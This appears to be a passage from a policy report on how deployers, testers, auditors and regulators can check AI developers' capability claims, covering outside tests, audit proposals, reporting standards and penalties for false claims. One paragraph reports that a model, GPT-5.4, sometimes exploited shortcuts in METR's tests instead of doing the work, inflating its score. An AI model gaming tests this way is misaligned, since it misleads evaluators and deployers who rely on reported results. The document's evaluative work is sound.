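In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. Bloom had marked the problems as open because he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing solutions in published papers. Weil soon deleted his post.

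GPT-5 had usefully found papers that an expert had missed, but the claim that the solutions were new was false. A proof checker could not have detected this because the proofs were correct. Bloom could correct the record quickly because the list was public and he knew it better than anyone. If a developer falsely claimed that its model had caught 30% more fraud at an unnamed insurer, nobody outside the two companies could correct the claim quickly.

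### Outside tests of Claude Mythos

Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability were harder to check because few outsiders could use the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did have access. Mythos failed to complete the institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system, but it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in 3 of 10 attempts. No model the institute had tested before had completed the network attack.

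The test confirmed that Mythos was a real advance, but the simulated network had no active defenders. The institute said it could not tell whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system. A bank therefore still had to find out how well its own defences would withstand Mythos.

Aisle, a cybersecurity firm, tested how exceptional Mythos was by giving small, cheap open models the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. The models "recovered much of the same analysis", according to American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model*. But the test does not show that the small models could have found the flaws by themselves, and finding a flaw among millions of lines of code is harder than analysing one that someone else has located. Aisle also had a commercial interest in the result, since its founder argues that the system built around a model matters more than the model.

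Aisle's result affects the two kinds of pressure on banks differently. If cheap models can do much of what Mythos does, a bank has less reason to compete for access to Mythos but more reason to fix its security flaws quickly, because attackers can use cheap models too.

Even these tests do not let outsiders repeat Anthropic's safety assessment. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) note in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that key sections of the company's risk report remained redacted and that its capability tests relied heavily on internal methods. They consider the release one of the most open so far, and argue that the most important safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce. They propose that developers who cannot show their evidence even to confidential reviewers should make weaker claims in scientific papers.

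### Who pays, who has access and how long a check takes

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, and its summary shows what a check can involve today (METR, 2026). METR had access to the model through Anthropic's programming interface and got some company information from a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It received no payment and wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit. METR concluded, partly from what Anthropic had told it, that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers.

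METR published its summary on 9 November, 47 days after the observations it describes, which date from 23 September. By then it had completed a broader assessment with much more inside information, and it refers readers to that assessment. If an insurer's board wants to launch within 30 days of a model's release, a check with a similar delay would arrive too late unless the tester began well before the release.

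*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four *AI Assurance Levels* to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 is the best current practice. At level 2, auditors would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. The levels apply to developers' claims about safety and security, so an insurer could not learn from an audit whether a model can process insurance claims.

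*Independent verification organisations* could come closer to what deployers need. These would be licensed groups of experts who check whether an AI system meets set criteria. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) want them to test systems where people use them, as well as the most advanced models. A finding would cover one version of a system, used for a stated purpose in a stated setting. A model might need no outside check to draft emails but would need one to screen job applicants. All four researchers belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so they have an interest in the idea.

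American laws are moving toward independent checking but require little of deployers so far. In September 2026, California created an official designation for verification organisations but did not require anyone to use them. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five such organisations. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to have annual outside audits, but only of catastrophic risks.

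| Arrangement | Who pays | What testers can see | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's check of Mythos 5.2 | Unpaid | The model and some company information | Before release |
| Audits at level 2, as Brundage and colleagues propose | Not settled; they want alternatives to payment by the audited company | More confidential information about the whole company | Periodic audits, new reviews after major changes and continuous monitoring |
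| Verification organisations, as Kalkar and colleagues propose | Companies, through a common fund that chooses the tester | What the tester requests and an oversight body approves, from developer and deployer | Before and during use, and again for each new version |
| A standards body that Hassabis proposed, as Taylor describes it | The leading developers | Models that developers volunteer | Up to 30 days before release |

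A tester who depends on a developer for business has a reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if they disliked the rating. Under a common fund, companies would pay but could not choose the tester. Testers can also avoid this conflict of interest by refusing payment, as METR did, but the developer still decides which testers get access.

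Deployers also have trouble with access, because they rarely hold the information a tester needs. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside developer for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor asked for data, the agency could not provide it completely or on time. The researchers recommend that testers be free to report that they had too little evidence, so that a company gains nothing by withholding it.

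Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have also given outside testers very little time. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

### Better reports of the tests themselves

Reporting standards are cheaper than new institutions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a checklist for developers who publish tests of whether their models could help people misuse chemical or biological agents. Under the checklist, developers should state which version they tested, how many times they ran the test, which safeguards were active and how well people do on the same questions. They should also state how long they had to interpret the results before deployment, which would show whether the developer itself was in a hurry.

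STREAM covers the quality of the report, so a developer could follow it perfectly and still describe a bad test. But most of its questions would also help a hospital judge a vendor's results. The Chinese hospitals that published accuracy figures for DeepSeek without their test data or methods would not have met such a standard.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks testers to state which of three claims they are testing: what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how it compares with other models. For the first, OpenAI recommends giving the model the strongest realistic set-up, with suitable tools and a generous budget. In one of the UK institute's cybersecurity tests, a budget ten times larger improved performance by up to 59%.

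A hospital with a simpler set-up and a smaller budget than those used in the test may get much less from the same model. OpenAI has good reason to test with strong set-ups, because a weak one can miss a dangerous capability, but strong set-ups also make its products look better. Reporting the set-up and the cost along with the score, as OpenAI advises, would help deployers judge whether to expect the same result.

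Testers should also check how the model got its score. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had sometimes exploited shortcuts in the tests instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A deployer that had planned around the first figure would have expected the model to complete tasks more than twice as long.

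### Penalties for false claims

American law already punishes some false claims about AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires companies to have evidence for what they advertise. Workado, for example, advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but independent testing found it 53% accurate on general text. The original result did not carry over because, according to the FTC, Workado had developed the underlying model to classify academic writing but sold it for a much wider range of text. In 2025, the FTC ordered the company to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

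DoNotPay, which sold what it called a robot lawyer, agreed to pay $193,000. According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. People who mislead investors can face criminal charges. In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. They said that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere had made the purchases by hand.

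Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a system that summarises patients' conditions, and advertised a rate of severe errors below one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate. In a 2024 settlement, Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain how it calculates any such figure it advertises.

These penalties may deter invented figures, but they do little to reduce the pressure from a new announcement. Investigators usually act long after customers have decided. The penalties can also be small compared with the gains from exaggeration. Ju found that companies that overstated their AI investment attracted more capital. A developer that publishes a true score on a favourable benchmark has usually broken no law, even if the score means little for a hospital. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for large developers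 that make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not cover ordinary boasts about a model's ability to do office work.

### Would confirming a claim speed up adoption?

People believe a confirmed claim more readily than an unconfirmed one, so checking could make deployers hurry more. Firms in the euro-area experiment planned to spend more on AI after they received accurate figures about their rivals. Similarly, Epoch partly automated making basic charts after its tests showed that Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one at the first attempt. But Epoch tested the model on Epoch's own work, so it learned more than an insurer would from a confirmed benchmark score.

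Whether checking causes more or less haste depends on how much deployers already believed the claims. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers make 100 announcements, half of them true and half exaggerated. Testers confirm 90% of the true claims and mistakenly confirm 10% of the exaggerated ones, so they confirm 45 + 5 = 50 claims, and 90% of those are true. A trusting board rushes a launch if it thinks a claim has at least a 40% chance of being true, while a sceptical board wants at least 60%. A rushed launch leads to a serious fault 10% of the time if the claim was true and 30% if it was exaggerated.

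| | Rushed launches | Serious faults |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting boards, no checks | 100 | 20 |
| Trusting boards, with checks | 50 | 6 |
| Sceptical boards, no checks | 0 | 0 |
| Sceptical boards, with checks | 50 | 6 |

Checks prevent 14 faults if boards are trusting and cause 6 if they are sceptical. Sceptical boards still gain something, because they had been ignoring 50 real advances. Judging by chief executives' complaints in BCG's survey, many boards are probably trusting. Even with checks, though, trusting boards rush 50 launches, nearly all after true claims.

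Testers could reduce this remaining haste by publishing failure rates and test conditions with the headline result. "Correct on 95% of insurance claims" sounds like a reason to launch. The report might add that the model missed one in five fraudulent claims and that the testers used only typed forms in English. An insurer that receives handwritten forms would then know the result might not apply to it, and its reviewers would know to test fraud detection first.

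The report should also include how well people do the same work. If an insurer used an AI system with a 5% error rate to handle 100,000 claims a year, the system would get 5,000 wrong. If the insurer's staff currently get 6,000 wrong, the system may be an improvement, and a long delay would harm customers. Failure rates can therefore support deployment as well as slow it. Boards could also ignore these rates, just as they can ignore their own reviewers. We do not yet know whether managers who see the rates plan a more careful review.

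Waiting for an independent check could give deployers more time for safety review. The insurer, for example, needs 60 days for its review but feels bound to launch 30 days after a model's release. If a check came out 47 days after the release and the board counted its 30 days from then, the insurer would have 77 days. This works only if competitors wait too, or if customers and regulators think less of a company that launches before anyone has confirmed the developer's claims.

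Testers could also confirm that a deployer has reviewed its system. In one version of the earlier two-insurer example, each insurer would carry out a full review if it could see that the other had done so. Confirming that the rival's AI system works would not help, because the insurer still wouldn't know whether the rival had skipped its review. Connecticut's pilot gives deployers a reason to accept this kind of check, since companies that pass verification can use it as supporting evidence if someone sues them.
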